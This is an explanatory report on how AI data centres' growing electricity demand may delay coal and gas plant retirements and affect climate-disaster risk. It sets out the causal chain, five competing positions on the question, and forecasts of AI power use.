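# AI's electricity demand, delayed fossil-fuel phase-out and climate-disaster risk

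## How electricity demand could affect climate disasters

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. AI uses only part of the electricity that data centres consume, but that part is growing fast. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, or around 3% of the world's total. In the United States, where this growth is largest, power companies have postponed closing some old coal and gas plants. This has raised concern that AI is slowing the move away from fossil fuels, and that the extra carbon dioxide will make climate disasters more likely or more severe.

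That claim is a chain with five links:

1. AI adds electricity demand.
2. The added demand keeps coal and gas plants open, or makes them run harder.
3. The plants therefore emit more carbon dioxide.
4. The extra carbon dioxide adds warming.
5. The extra warming changes the risk of disasters.

Each link between electricity demand and climate disasters has to be estimated, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the added demand. Each estimate has a sign (whether the effect raises or lowers risk), a size and an uncertainty. For the effect of carbon dioxide on warming, the sign is settled and the size is fairly well known, at about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes emitted. For the effect of added demand on fossil-fuel use, even the sign is uncertain. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026) describes data centres as "anchor loads"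 because their owners sign long contracts that make it easier for developers to borrow money for new wind, solar or nuclear plants. If the contracts brought forward enough clean supply, a grid could burn less fossil fuel than it otherwise would have.

AI's electricity demand could affect climate disasters through a chain of causes, and the size of the final effect depends on multiplying the effects at each link. If fossil plants supply only a twentieth of the added electricity, the effect on disasters is a twentieth of what it would be if they supplied all of it, however solid the climate science is. Uncertainty also accumulates along the chain. If five links each have an independent 80% probability of holding, the probability that all five hold is only 33%.

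The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has guidance for its report writers on describing risk. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) discusses statements that the risk to a system becomes high at a specific level of warming. Confidence in such a statement will usually be no higher than confidence that the warming changes the rainfall or heat behind the risk. A looser statement, that further warming will increase the risk, can have high confidence even when the size of the increase is uncertain. Similarly, the claim that AI's electricity demand raises disaster risk somewhat is much easier to defend than any particular estimate of the increase, but also much less informative.

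### Coal before the boom

Coal power was already declining in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where it peaked in 2007 and had fallen by 52% by 2023. The think tank Ember (2024) attributes 87% of that fall to growth in wind and solar. Gas mattered more in the United States, where coal produced half of all electricity as recently as 2005. Fortune (2025) attributes the drop since then to shale gas drilling and renewables, and Fell and colleagues' *The Fall of Coal* (2018) likewise traced the decline to gas prices and wind power, not to a political "war on coal". Plants that stayed open ran less. By 2019 the US coal fleet was producing less than half the electricity it could have, according to Inside Climate News' *Coal-Fired Power Plants Hit a Milestone in Reduced Operation*.

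Flat electricity demand also hurt coal, along with cheap gas, according to the consultancy Analysis Group (2023). When total demand stands still, a new wind farm or gas plant can only sell electricity by taking sales from an older plant. US demand grew by 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019. Since 2020 it has grown by about 1.7% a year, driven by data centres, according to *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Even so, the November edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that coal's share of US generation will keep shrinking, from 17% in 2025 to 15% in 2027.

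### Capacity and energy

A gigawatt (GW) measures power at one moment, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy over time. One GW is 1,000 megawatts (MW). One GW sustained for a year equals 8.76 TWh.

The owner of J.H. Campbell, a coal plant in Michigan, planned to close it at the end of May 2025, but the US Department of Energy ordered it to stay open. The plant has a capacity of 1,420 MW, so it would produce 12.4 TWh a year if it always ran at full power. Coal plants produce less than their maximum because they need repairs and because cheaper plants often undercut them. The share of its maximum output that a plant actually produces is called its capacity factor. The trade publication Utility Dive's *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?* (2026) used EIA data to calculate that Campbell's capacity factor was 46% from June 2025 to March 2026, compared with nearly 66% in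 the same months of the four previous years. Over a full year, 66% would be about 8.2 TWh and 46% about 5.7 TWh.

Campbell generated almost a third less electricity than it had in the past, but 5.7 TWh more than it would have if it had closed, which is the comparison that matters here. The 5.7 TWh overstates the extra fossil generation, because if Campbell had closed, other plants would have had to replace its electricity, and some of those burn gas or coal too.

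### How a grid chooses which plants run

Grid operators have to match electricity demand, which changes by the hour. As EIA's *Electric generator dispatch depends on system demand* (2012) explains, they generally start the plants with the lowest running costs first and add plants that cost more to run as demand rises. This sequence is called the merit order. Construction costs don't affect the order, because the owner has already spent that money. Wind, solar, hydroelectric and nuclear plants come early because they need little or no fuel, and old oil and gas turbines come last.

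This example uses an invented grid with four plants. Demand is 1,600 MW for eight hours at night, 2,400 MW for twelve hours in the day and 2,900 MW for four hours in the evening. A new data centre then adds a constant 400 MW. Each arrow runs from a plant's output before the data centre opens to its output afterwards.

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Running cost per MWh | Night (MW) | Day (MW) | Evening (MW) |
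|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1,000 | $10 | 1,000 → 1,000 | 1,000 → 1,000 | 1,000 → 1,000 |
| Gas | 1,000 | $25 | 600 → 1,000 | 1,000 → 1,000 | 1,000 → 1,000 |
| Coal | 1,000 | $35 | 0 → 0 | 400 → 800 | 900 → 1,000 |
| Oil | 500 | $150 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 300 |
| Demand | | | 1,600 → 2,000 | 2,400 → 2,800 | 2,900 → 3,300 |

The same data centre's electricity comes from gas at night, coal in the daytime and mostly oil in the evening. Of the 9,600 MWh it uses in a day, coal supplies 5,200, gas 3,200 and oil 1,200. The nuclear plant supplies none of it, because it was already running at full output. The coal plant's capacity factor rises from 35% to 57%.

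The order also depends on fuel prices. If gas became more expensive than coal, the two plants would swap places and the coal plant would run far more, even if demand didn't change. Cheap gas let efficient gas plants displace coal after about 2008. Hodge and Antonio of the EIA attributed a 13% rise in US coal generation in 2025 to higher gas prices and cold weather.

Real grids are more complicated than the table. A big coal plant can't easily switch off every night, so it would probably keep running at low output and slightly reduce the gas plant's output. The EIA lists start-up times, air permits and congested power lines among the reasons operators depart from strict cost order.

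### Plants that stay open and hardly run

Before the data centre arrived, the oil plant in the example never ran, but the grid still needed it as a backup. Without it, the grid had 3,000 MW of plants for an evening peak of 2,900 MW, so a hot day or one breakdown would have caused blackouts. Operators therefore want capacity above the expected peak, called the reserve margin. After the data centre arrives, the evening peak is 3,300 MW, which the grid can't meet without the oil plant.

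Engineers call plants like this peakers. They make up 19% of US generating capacity but produce about 3% of the electricity, according to a Government Accountability Office report cited in Reuters' *AI data centers are forcing dirty ‘peaker’ power plants back into service* (2025). They can earn money just for being available. In PJM, the grid that covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and the world's densest cluster of data centres, the price paid for availability at peak times rose by more than 800% in a year. NRG Energy then withdrew its plan to retire the eight oil-fired units at its Fisk site in Chicago. Reuters counted about 23 fossil plants in PJM that were due to retire in 2025 or soon after. By December 2025, owners, the grid operator and the federal government had delayed or cancelled 13 of these retirements, 11 of them at peakers.

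The number of plants ordered to stay open is a poor measure of how much carbon dioxide they emit, because some barely run. The Department of Energy also ordered two units at the Eddystone plant near Philadelphia to stay open. Together they have about 760 MW of capacity, more than half of Campbell's, but Utility Dive found that they ran at a capacity factor of 0.5%. That is roughly 0.03 TWh in a year, compared with 5.7 TWh for Campbell. The 730 MW coal unit at Centralia, in Washington state, had generated no electricity under its order by late April 2026.

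### Four things called "delay"

A phase-out delay is the extra time a coal or gas plant runs, or the extra electricity it generates, compared with the counterfactual, but people use "delay" for four different events.

A delayed phase-out sometimes means that a plant's retirement date has moved. US owners planned to retire 12.3 GW of generating capacity in 2025 but retired 4.6 GW, the least since 2008, according to EIA's *Retirement delays of U.S. electric generating capacity may continue in 2026* (2026). These delays are the easiest to count because owners report their plans. But the count measures capacity, and a delayed retirement can add no emissions, as happened at Centralia.

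Higher electricity demand can make a plant run more hours without changing its closing date. The EIA modelled this in a March 2026 analysis that raised demand growth and held the set of power plants fixed. In its baseline, US coal plants generate 68 TWh less in 2027 than in 2025. With faster demand growth, they generate only 37 TWh less. The 31 TWh difference is more than five times the Campbell plant's yearly output, and none of it comes from postponed retirements. Coal generation still falls in the faster-growth scenario, so a falling total doesn't rule out a delay in the phase-out.

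A third use of "delayed phase-out" covers new gas plants. The utility Entergy Louisiana has proposed more than 2 GW of gas capacity in connection with a campus planned by Meta. Other developers are building power plants at data centres to supply them directly, and the IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of this on-site gas may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the US. Emissions from new plants don't result from old plants closing late, but they may matter more in the long run. A new plant can run for decades, while the Department of Energy's emergency orders keeping old plants open last 90 days at a time, though so far the department has renewed them. Gas emits about 60% less carbon dioxide than coal, so a new gas plant cuts emissions if it replaces a coal plant but adds to them if it only serves new demand.

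Finally, a clean replacement can arrive late. A wind farm meant to replace a coal plant may wait years for permits and a grid connection while the coal plant keeps running. New demand can have the same effect even when the replacement arrives on time. If a second nuclear plant supplying a steady 400 MW opened on the invented grid described earlier on the same day as the data centre, its output would offset the new demand. The coal plant would still generate 8,400 MWh a day, but without the data centre it would have generated 2,000. A comparison of this year's figures with last year's would miss this effect.

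Growing electricity demand can also delay the phase-out by using clean power that would otherwise have replaced fossil generation. This kind of delay is the hardest to see, and worldwide it may matter most. Lempriere (2026) reports in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*, citing Ember's annual review, that wind and solar met 99% of the growth in electricity demand in 2025 and fossil generation fell by 0.2%. Had demand grown more slowly, the same wind and solar plants would have reduced fossil generation further. But if companies built some of those plants only because demand was growing, the delay is smaller than this comparison suggests.

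### From warming to disaster

Disaster risk is the expected harm from extreme events. Reisinger and colleagues break climate risk into hazard (the damaging event itself), exposure (who and what is in its way) and vulnerability (how badly the event would harm them). A heatwave over an empty desert, for example, kills nobody because nobody is exposed to it.

A hypothetical city of one million people has a 5% chance each year of a heatwave with three days at 40°C, which would kill 20 in every 100,000 residents. The heatwave's probability and severity describe the hazard, and the million residents are the exposure. The death rate reflects vulnerability, which depends on how many people are old or ill, who has air conditioning, and whether anyone checks on neighbours who live alone. The heatwave would kill 200 people, so the expected toll is 10 deaths a year.

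If warming raises the yearly chance from 5% to 6%, the expected toll rises from 10 to 12. If the city also grows to 1.5 million people, the toll reaches 18. If the city then opens cooling centres and halves the death rate, the toll falls to 9, which is lower than at the start even though the hazard is worse. Warming still adds 1.5 expected deaths in that last case, because the toll would have been 7.5 at the old 5% chance. Reisinger and colleagues note that social and economic change can reverse even the direction in which a risk moves. They also warn that event attribution studies, which estimate how much human-caused warming changed the likelihood or intensity of a particular event, often use the phrase "fraction of attributable risk" when they have measured only the change in the hazard.

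Power plants can also affect vulnerability directly. A blackout during a heatwave cuts off air conditioning, and NRG defends peakers like Fisk partly because they prevent blackouts in heatwaves and winter storms. The company profits from keeping Fisk open, but its argument is fair. On a very hot evening the plant may lower the risk for people in Chicago, while its carbon dioxide adds a very small amount to the hazard everywhere for centuries. Data centres are part of the reason the city needs the plant, because they raise the evening peak.

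## Five views on whether AI's power demand raises climate risk

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that AI is raising electricity demand. People disagree about which power plants meet the demand, how much their carbon dioxide matters, and whether AI lowers emissions or saves lives elsewhere. Most views fall into five overlapping positions. The International Energy Agency, for example, has published figures that support three of them.

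### Fossil plants stay open, and every tonne does harm

Three American campaign groups, Frontier Group, Environment America Research & Policy Center and US PIRG Education Fund, argued for Earth Day in April 2026 that data center growth threatens progress toward a cleaner grid. All three belong to The Public Interest Network, so they represent something closer to one view than three. According to Frontier Group's *Data center growth threatens air quality and progress toward cleaner energy grid* (2026), the press release for the groups' two research papers, owners were closing US coal plants fast enough in 2022 to leave the grid free of coal by 2040, but at the current pace some plants would last until 2065. The groups attribute the slowdown to utilities' response to rising demand "from data centers and other sources".

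Robinson (2026) reports in *Datacenter boom keeps dirty coal plants alive in the US* that about 40% of the coal closures and fuel switches due by the end of 2025 had not happened. The groups whose papers Robinson describes list 15 "zombie power plants" kept open past their planned closing dates. They estimate that these plants emitted nearly 65 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2023, more than the net emissions of Massachusetts in 2022.

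They also point to new gas plants. Owners plan to retire 13.2 GW of gas capacity by 2030, while developers plan to add 41.8 GW. A gas plant typically lasts 30 to 40 years, so one that opens in 2028 could still be burning gas in the 2060s, whatever happens to the data centre it was meant to supply. Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) counts at least 74 gas plants planned to supply data centres.

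All of this depends on what would have happened without AI, and the groups don't always state that claim equally strongly. Quentin Good, a policy analyst at Frontier Group, said the delayed coal plants "would not be polluting and burning coal if not for AI", according to E&E News' *AI gives coal plants a lifeline as Trump makes them dirtier*. The press release is more cautious because it adds "and other sources". The timing supports Good's claim, since utilities postponed many of the closures before President Trump took office and federal pressure can't explain those. But utilities cited the administration in at least two cases.

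Much of the groups' concern is about air pollution, such as sulphur dioxide and mercury. Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues (2026) make the climate case more fully in *Data Center Power Play*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group. They modelled the US grid with and without growth in data-centre demand, and found that under current policies the growth raises power-plant carbon dioxide emissions by 19% to 29% in 2035.

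Clemmer and colleagues converted emissions into climate damage using the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the worldwide damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, including damage from floods, droughts, wildfires and extreme heat. They put the damage from the added data-centre demand at about $1.5 trillion for 2026 to 2035, compared with $32 billion in health damage from the same plants' air pollution.

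The social cost of carbon assigns a cost to every tonne of carbon dioxide, however few are emitted. On this view, a data centre's emissions add to climate risk even though nobody could trace a particular flood to them. Each tonne slightly increases the expected damage, which falls on billions of people.

This position accepts all five links in the chain from electricity demand to disasters, but it doesn't treat the second link as inevitable. Clemmer and colleagues estimate that if Congress restored the clean-energy tax credits it cut in 2025, US power-plant emissions would fall by a third between 2026 and 2035, even if data-centre demand more than doubled. They attribute the harm to the combination of fast-growing demand and weak climate policy. Frontier Group and its partners similarly call for more energy efficiency, fewer barriers to clean power and continued plant closures.

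### The effect is real but small

People who take this position accept the same five links but disagree about the size of the effect. The IEA projects that emissions associated with data centres will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions worldwide. That figure includes all data centres, so AI's share is smaller.

Ten years of emissions at 350 million tonnes a year would add up to 3.5 billion tonnes. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that would cause only about 0.0016°C of warming. No study of an individual heatwave or flood could detect such a change, and most other decisions about energy matter more.

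The IEA is the best-known source of the numbers. It doesn't campaign for the conclusion, but its analysts make the point about scale in other settings. They looked at share prices to see whether investors expected AI to lift the whole energy industry. They found no such effect, and wrote that AI's demand is "simply too small in the context of the energy sector as a whole". They also argue that energy policy and energy technology affect demand far more than any boost AI gives to economic growth.

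Coal's long-term decline is a second reason to think the effect is small. The EIA still expects coal's share of US generation to shrink through 2027, despite the growth of data centres. If data centres only delay this decline, the extra emissions are limited to the years of delay. The argument would be weaker if some plants never closed, because their extra emissions would continue indefinitely.

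Whether 2% seems small depends partly on the comparison. The same 350 million tonnes is more than five times what Massachusetts emits. Almost any single source of carbon dioxide is small relative to the world's total, and if every source were excused for that reason, nobody would cut anything. That is a good reason not to ignore data centres, but it doesn't mean the estimate of how much they add to warming is wrong.

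The 2% is also a projection, and the IEA thinks it could be too low. The agency expects shortages of chips and grid equipment to hold demand back until about 2030, and thinks an "even higher upside case" is possible after that.

### AI will more than repay its emissions

Optimists argue that AI's power demand may lower climate risk rather than raise it. They base this on who pays for new power plants and what people use AI for.

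The argument about power plants is that data centres lead to more clean electricity generation. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have all committed to 100% carbon-free electricity and net-zero emissions by 2030 or 2040. Clemmer and colleagues, who are not optimists, report that Google signed 170 agreements between 2010 and 2024 to buy more than 22 GW of clean power, including over 8 GW in 2024. Contracts like these make data centres "anchor loads", whose demand gets some plants built that otherwise wouldn't be.

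If that is right, a data centre changes the mix of power plants on its grid, so comparing its consumption with the current mix is misleading. The IEA thinks the AI boom could also speed up deployment and innovation in the electricity sector, provided spending continues and governments support it. One data-centre operator recently signed a deal for the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the size of the previous record-holder. Early buyers who pay high prices for new kinds of batteries or reactors can make them cheaper for later buyers.

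The model behind the Union of Concerned Scientists' estimate can't be used to test this. It assumes that demand is always met at the lowest cost, and Clemmer and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore leaves out technology companies' offers to pay above-market prices to restart nuclear plants or build new ones. They reply to the optimists that the companies' emissions have risen anyway, with Google's up 51% since 2019.

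The argument about uses is that AI could reduce total emissions even if data centres don't run on clean power. A coal plant in Ohio might stay open for AI, for example, while AI helps factories and power grids elsewhere waste less energy. The IEA estimates that already well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035 (around 3,600 TWh), or about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is nearly four times the 950 TWh the agency expects data centres to consume in 2030. The comparison is rough, since much of the energy saved would be fuel rather than electricity, but even a quarter of those savings would roughly match data centres' consumption.

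The IEA says the savings are conditional on companies and governments overcoming the barriers to using AI more widely. They have not yet done so. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* draws on the same IEA work, in which energy companies named a lack of digital skills as their biggest obstacle. Technology firms can order a data centre today, but the savings require thousands of other businesses to change how they operate.

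Supporters also differ on how much of this will happen without regulation. *Data centers are slowing America's shift away from coal* (Bittle, 2026) reports that some claimed data centres would draw investment into infrastructure and clean energy and so reduce both bills and emissions. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, thinks that could happen but currently isn't happening. Its *A Better Path to Managing Data Center Load Growth* argues that data centres "done right" could "self-fund new zero-carbon energy investments" if states made their incentives conditional on it. NRDC is therefore close to the Union of Concerned Scientists on policy, though its account of what data centres could do sounds more like Google's.

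### Keeping plants open is the safer course

The US Department of Energy and the National Coal Council, which advises it, want coal plants to stay open. Their main argument is that new power plants can't be built quickly enough to meet demand. The Department of Energy (2025) estimates that the country needs another 100 GW of supply at peak hours by 2030, half of it for data centres. Companies can build a data centre in 18 months, but adding the power plants to serve it takes more than three times as long.

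Meanwhile, owners plan to retire 104 GW of existing plants by 2030, and developers will add only 22 GW of new plants that can run around the clock, according to *U.S. Grid Faces Urgent Reliability Challenges Amid AI-Driven Load Growth* (2025), the law firm Sidley's summary of the department's grid report. The department concludes that the grid faces a significant risk of widespread outages. Even someone who wants a grid powered by wind and solar could accept a few more years of coal because of this timing gap. But the department goes further and argues that wind and solar "will not meet reliability demands".

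The National Coal Council's *Maximizing the Value of the U.S. Coal Fleet* (2026) gives the coal industry's view. The US has 168 GW of coal plants left. Owners have closed or converted 154 GW since 2010 and plan to retire another 60 GW by 2035. The council wants the government to prevent those retirements, and its 19 recommendations include looser environmental rules, subsidies and new coal plants. It calculates that replacing the retiring plants with wind and solar would cost at least $3 billion a year more than keeping them.

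*Coal's comeback* (McClallen, 2026) quotes the council's chair, Jim Grech, who argues that running coal plants as hard as owners used to run them "could satisfy several years of growth for the U.S. grid". Grech is also chief executive of Peabody Energy, a coal producer, but the arithmetic is plausible. Raising the fleet's capacity factor by ten percentage points would add about 147 TWh a year. Coal emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the extra generation would emit about 150 million tonnes a year, minus whatever the plants it replaced would have emitted.

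The council points to Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, when coal plants raised their output more than any other source on the storm's peak day. The department and the council talk more about outages, cost and national strength than about deaths, but their argument easily extends to deaths. In the hypothetical city of one million people described earlier, a severe heatwave has a 5% chance of occurring each year and kills 200 people. Suppose that a blackout during the heatwave would double the number of deaths, and that closing a coal plant would raise the chance of such a blackout by ten percentage points. The closure would then cause one extra expected death a year in that city (5% × 10% × 200).

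The ten percentage points in that example are invented, and the real dispute is over how large the figure is. Batteries, new power lines or data centres that cut their consumption for a few hours might prevent the same blackout. Earthjustice's *Powering the AI Race* argues that old coal plants are poorly suited to this because they are expensive to run and slow to start, while data centres' demand can change quickly.

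This position agrees with the campaigners about the link between demand and fossil plants. Greenpeace's *Meet the coal plants that Trump and AI are restarting* cites a September 2025 interview in which Chris Wright, the energy secretary, described AI data centres as a major driver for keeping coal plants running. In *The Trump Administration Is Reaffirming Coal's Role In American Energy Dominance*, the Department of Energy boasts that it has "saved" more than 17 GW of coal power. Wright and Good therefore both think that AI is keeping coal plants open, though they disagree about almost everything else.

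Carbon dioxide plays little part in this case, and the council's slides on its report don't mention it. The Department of Energy's *New National Coal Council Reports Reinforce HGEO's Coal Research Priorities* (2026) explains that the department's coal research office supports capturing carbon dioxide from coal plants as a way of getting more value from the fleet. Robinson reports that Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, argued in 2025 that winning the AI race with China mattered more than stopping climate change. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, supports that ranking by arguing that AI may become one of the main sources of national strength and needs "highly reliable and dispatchable electricity".

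This position also currently sets US policy. Blum (2026), in *Trump's 'largest deregulatory action ever' in the power sector*, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rolled back emissions rules for power plants in September 2026, which will keep old coal plants running longer.

### Economic growth matters more than data centres

The other four positions are mostly about electricity. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, also consider the effect of AI making people richer. A more productive economy produces and consumes more, and automation adds machines that use energy. Unless that extra energy is clean, emissions rise even if every data centre runs on solar power.

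Ye and colleagues estimated the effect by adding AI to DICE, a widely used model that links the world economy to the climate. They considered two futures, both with weak climate policy. In the modest one, AI affects growth about as much as earlier computers and communications technology did. Income per person grows by around 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. Without AI, that growth would slow to 1.8% by 2100. An extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year for fifty years would make the economy about 16% larger.

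In this modest future, the extra growth adds 12.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100, and computing adds 9.9 billion. In their other future, where AI is as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, growth adds 21.2 billion tonnes and computing adds 40.4 billion. Growth is therefore the larger effect only if AI turns out to be fairly ordinary. In both futures, though, a forecast that left out growth would miss at least a third of the added emissions.

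The IEA thinks growth will matter less than this. It expects AI to help mostly office-based industries in rich countries, where extra income requires relatively little energy, and estimates that the resulting growth would raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. But even a 1% rise is at least 1,200 TWh, more than the agency expects all data centres to consume in 2030, so growth could still matter as much as data centres do.

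Ye and colleagues accept that AI's electricity demand would delay the fossil-fuel phase-out and worsen climate hazards, and they add that AI could also raise emissions in a second way. But AI can also improve weather forecasts and flood warnings, which would make people less vulnerable to a given storm. In their modest scenario, this help is large enough that each tonne emitted in 2025 does $61 of damage, compared with $84 in a world without AI.

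They do not oppose AI, and estimate that with weak climate policy the climate costs cancel a fifth to a quarter of its economic gains. They find that a well-chosen carbon tax would cut the loss to less than 4% and make investing in AI more worthwhile, because a hotter world would reduce the returns.

### Where the positions part

The campaigners' claim that every tonne does harm and the claim that the effect is small can both be true. Clemmer and colleagues estimate the added emissions in 2035 at 229 million tonnes, under a mid-range forecast of data-centre demand. That would raise emissions from US power plants by 19%, but it is only a little over 1% of the electricity sector's worldwide emissions, if the IEA's projection of the world total is right. Someone could accept both percentages and think the extra warming negligible for any one city, yet still think the worldwide damage worth preventing.

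The sharper disagreements come from optimists and supporters of coal. Optimists dispute the facts at the second and third links because they expect clean-power contracts and energy savings to cancel the emissions. Supporters of coal accept the second link but think the plants prevent a more urgent danger. The table shows each position on the five links.

| Position | AI adds demand | Fossil plants run more | More carbon dioxide | More warming | Higher disaster risk |
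|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tonne does harm | Yes | Yes, under current policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real but small | Yes | Yes, for a time | Yes, a small share of the total | Yes, but tiny | Yes, but tiny |
| AI repays its emissions | Yes | Disputed: data centres pay for clean plants | Disputed: AI saves more elsewhere | No, if emissions fall overall | No, if emissions fall overall |
| Keep plants open | Yes | Yes, and they should | Largely ignored | Largely ignored | Disputed: blackouts are the nearer danger |
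| Growth matters more | Yes | Not modelled plant by plant | Yes, and growth adds more | Yes | Yes, though AI improves warnings |

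## How much electricity AI will need

The world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). That was 17% more than in 2024, while world electricity demand grew by 3%. In its annual outlook in November 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Given how uncertain these numbers are, that is practically the same as its earlier central projection of 950 TWh, or about 3% of world demand.

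Data centres also handle email, video and bank records, so the IEA tracks AI-focused ones separately. Their electricity consumption rose by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to more than triple by 2030, to around 465 TWh. That implies they used about 150 TWh in 2025. Their share of all data-centre consumption would rise from a third to about half, and they would account for two-thirds of the growth. The split between AI and other uses is rough, since some AI runs in ordinary data centres.

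### Compared with other uses

The IEA forecasts that world electricity demand will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres account for a little under 10% of that 5,400 TWh increase, and AI-focused ones for about 6%. The other main causes are industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. China accounts for close to half of the increase, nearly six times as much as all the world's data centres.

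Cooling is a large competing use of new electricity supply. In *IEA*, an article for the news site Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) reports that cooling will drive 40% of the rise in "useful energy" over the next decade. Useful energy measures the service people receive, such as the heat an air conditioner removes. A good air conditioner removes several units of heat for each unit of electricity, so the 40% is not a share of electricity growth and can't be compared directly with the figure for data centres.

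In the United States, by contrast, data centres account for about half of the expected growth in electricity demand. In the states and cities where they are most concentrated, they already use 20% to 30% of the electricity. A utility there may see demand from its largest customers double while total world demand barely changes.

### How forecasters get their numbers

The IEA's model starts with industry projections of how many servers manufacturers will ship over the next five years, especially servers with the specialised chips used for AI. In the central projection, shipments of these chips more than double between 2025 and 2030, and by 2030 the industry adds about 20 GW of AI servers a year. Electricity consumption then depends on how hard the servers run and how much power the building uses for cooling and other overheads. Overheads add 10% to 20% in the best large data centres and 50%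 to 70% in older ones.

This method has the advantage that the number of servers in use cannot exceed the number made. Its weakness is that the projections come from the industry and reach only a few years ahead.

Other forecasters start with the requests that developers must make to connect data centres to the grid. The grid operator studies each request to see whether the grid can handle the extra demand. In Texas, requests from large users, mostly data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 GW. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

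These totals overstate real demand. A request costs far less than a data centre, so a developer can apply in several places and build in one, or apply without having a customer. Developers also tend to request more power than they need at first, because they fill a building with servers gradually. James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, said in November 2026 that queues were "overstated across the country and especially in ERCOT", the Texas grid, and blamed speculation by developers (Howland 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). His remark is more persuasive because Vistra profits when electricity demand rises.

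Limits on chip production suggest that the requests could be greatly exaggerated. Analysts estimate that the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year worldwide through 2027. Data centres have requested 160 GW in Texas alone. If all of that were for AI, it would take more than five years of global production at that rate, even after allowing for the power used for cooling.

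Company spending is another guide to future electricity demand. The largest technology companies and specialist AI cloud firms plan capital expenditure of $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt including its computers, so $715 billion would buy 14 to 18 GW if all of it went on such data centres. But the price of memory rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, so some of the extra spending buys the same computers at a higher price. A forecast that assumed electricity use would rise in step with spending would be too high.

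Forecasts for the United States vary widely because analysts use different methods and assumptions. Carter, King and colleagues (2026) compared projections for 2030 in *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group. The highest exceeded the lowest by more than the current electricity demand of California and Florida combined. They attribute part of the gap to forecasts based on requests to connect to the grid, which are too high.

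Carter and colleagues modelled two cases. In the baseline, data centres use the equivalent of 10% of US electricity generation in 2030 and 12% in 2035. In the high case, which assumes that their consumption grows at a 30% faster annual rate until 2030, the shares are 14% and 18%. The difference between the two cases in 2030 is around 200 TWh, about 35 times what the Campbell coal plant in Michigan would generate in a year at its recent rate.

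Although connection requests exaggerate demand, careful forecasts have also tended to rise. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, has raised its 2024 estimate for 2030 by 55% to 65%.

### Cheaper tasks and heavier ones

The energy AI needs for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently. Programmers have found ways to get the same answer with less computation, and each generation of chips does more with the same electricity. Google reported that the energy used by the median prompt to its Gemini assistant fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours.

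Simple questions to AI systems add little to data centres' electricity use. The IEA calculated the electricity needed if people asked 10 billion questions a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, and each used a generous 1 watt-hour. The total would be about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use now.

Consumption still rose because people use AI more and for more demanding tasks. If each task took a tenth of the energy it took a year earlier while total consumption rose by 50%, AI systems would have done fifteen times as much work. That multiple is only a rough estimate, because the tenfold figure doesn't cover everything that AI-focused data centres do, such as training new models.

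Agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one, are the main reason to expect AI's electricity demand to keep growing. The IEA estimates that chips use about 0.05 watt-hours when a medium-sized model produces a simple piece of text, and about 50 watt-hours when an agent reasons at length. Ten billion of these agent tasks a day would use around 180 TWh a year. If the energy per task then fell tenfold, the same number of tasks would use 18 TWh, and demand would keep growing only if people gave agents more than ten times as many tasks.

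The forecasts depend heavily on rapid growth in new uses of AI, such as agents. Kauf (2026), in a June 2026 presentation for the IEA titled *Key questions on energy and AI*, argued that planned investment and projected consumption imply surging growth in these uses. AI companies have not said how they will divide their planned capacity between agents, video, training and other work, so outsiders can check how many servers the companies are buying, but not whether customers will want all the computing those servers can provide.

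### Shortages slow the growth

Manufacturers and grid operators can't keep up with what AI companies want to build. The IEA expects the shortage of memory chips to last until at least late 2027, since a new chip factory takes about two years to open. Buyers wait two to three years for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. A gas turbine can take around five years to arrive, and a grid connection takes five to ten years in many places.

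Local opposition adds to the delays. It blocked or delayed 20 US data center projects, worth an estimated $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that opposition and shortages of equipment and skilled workers now threaten even projects backed by big technology companies.

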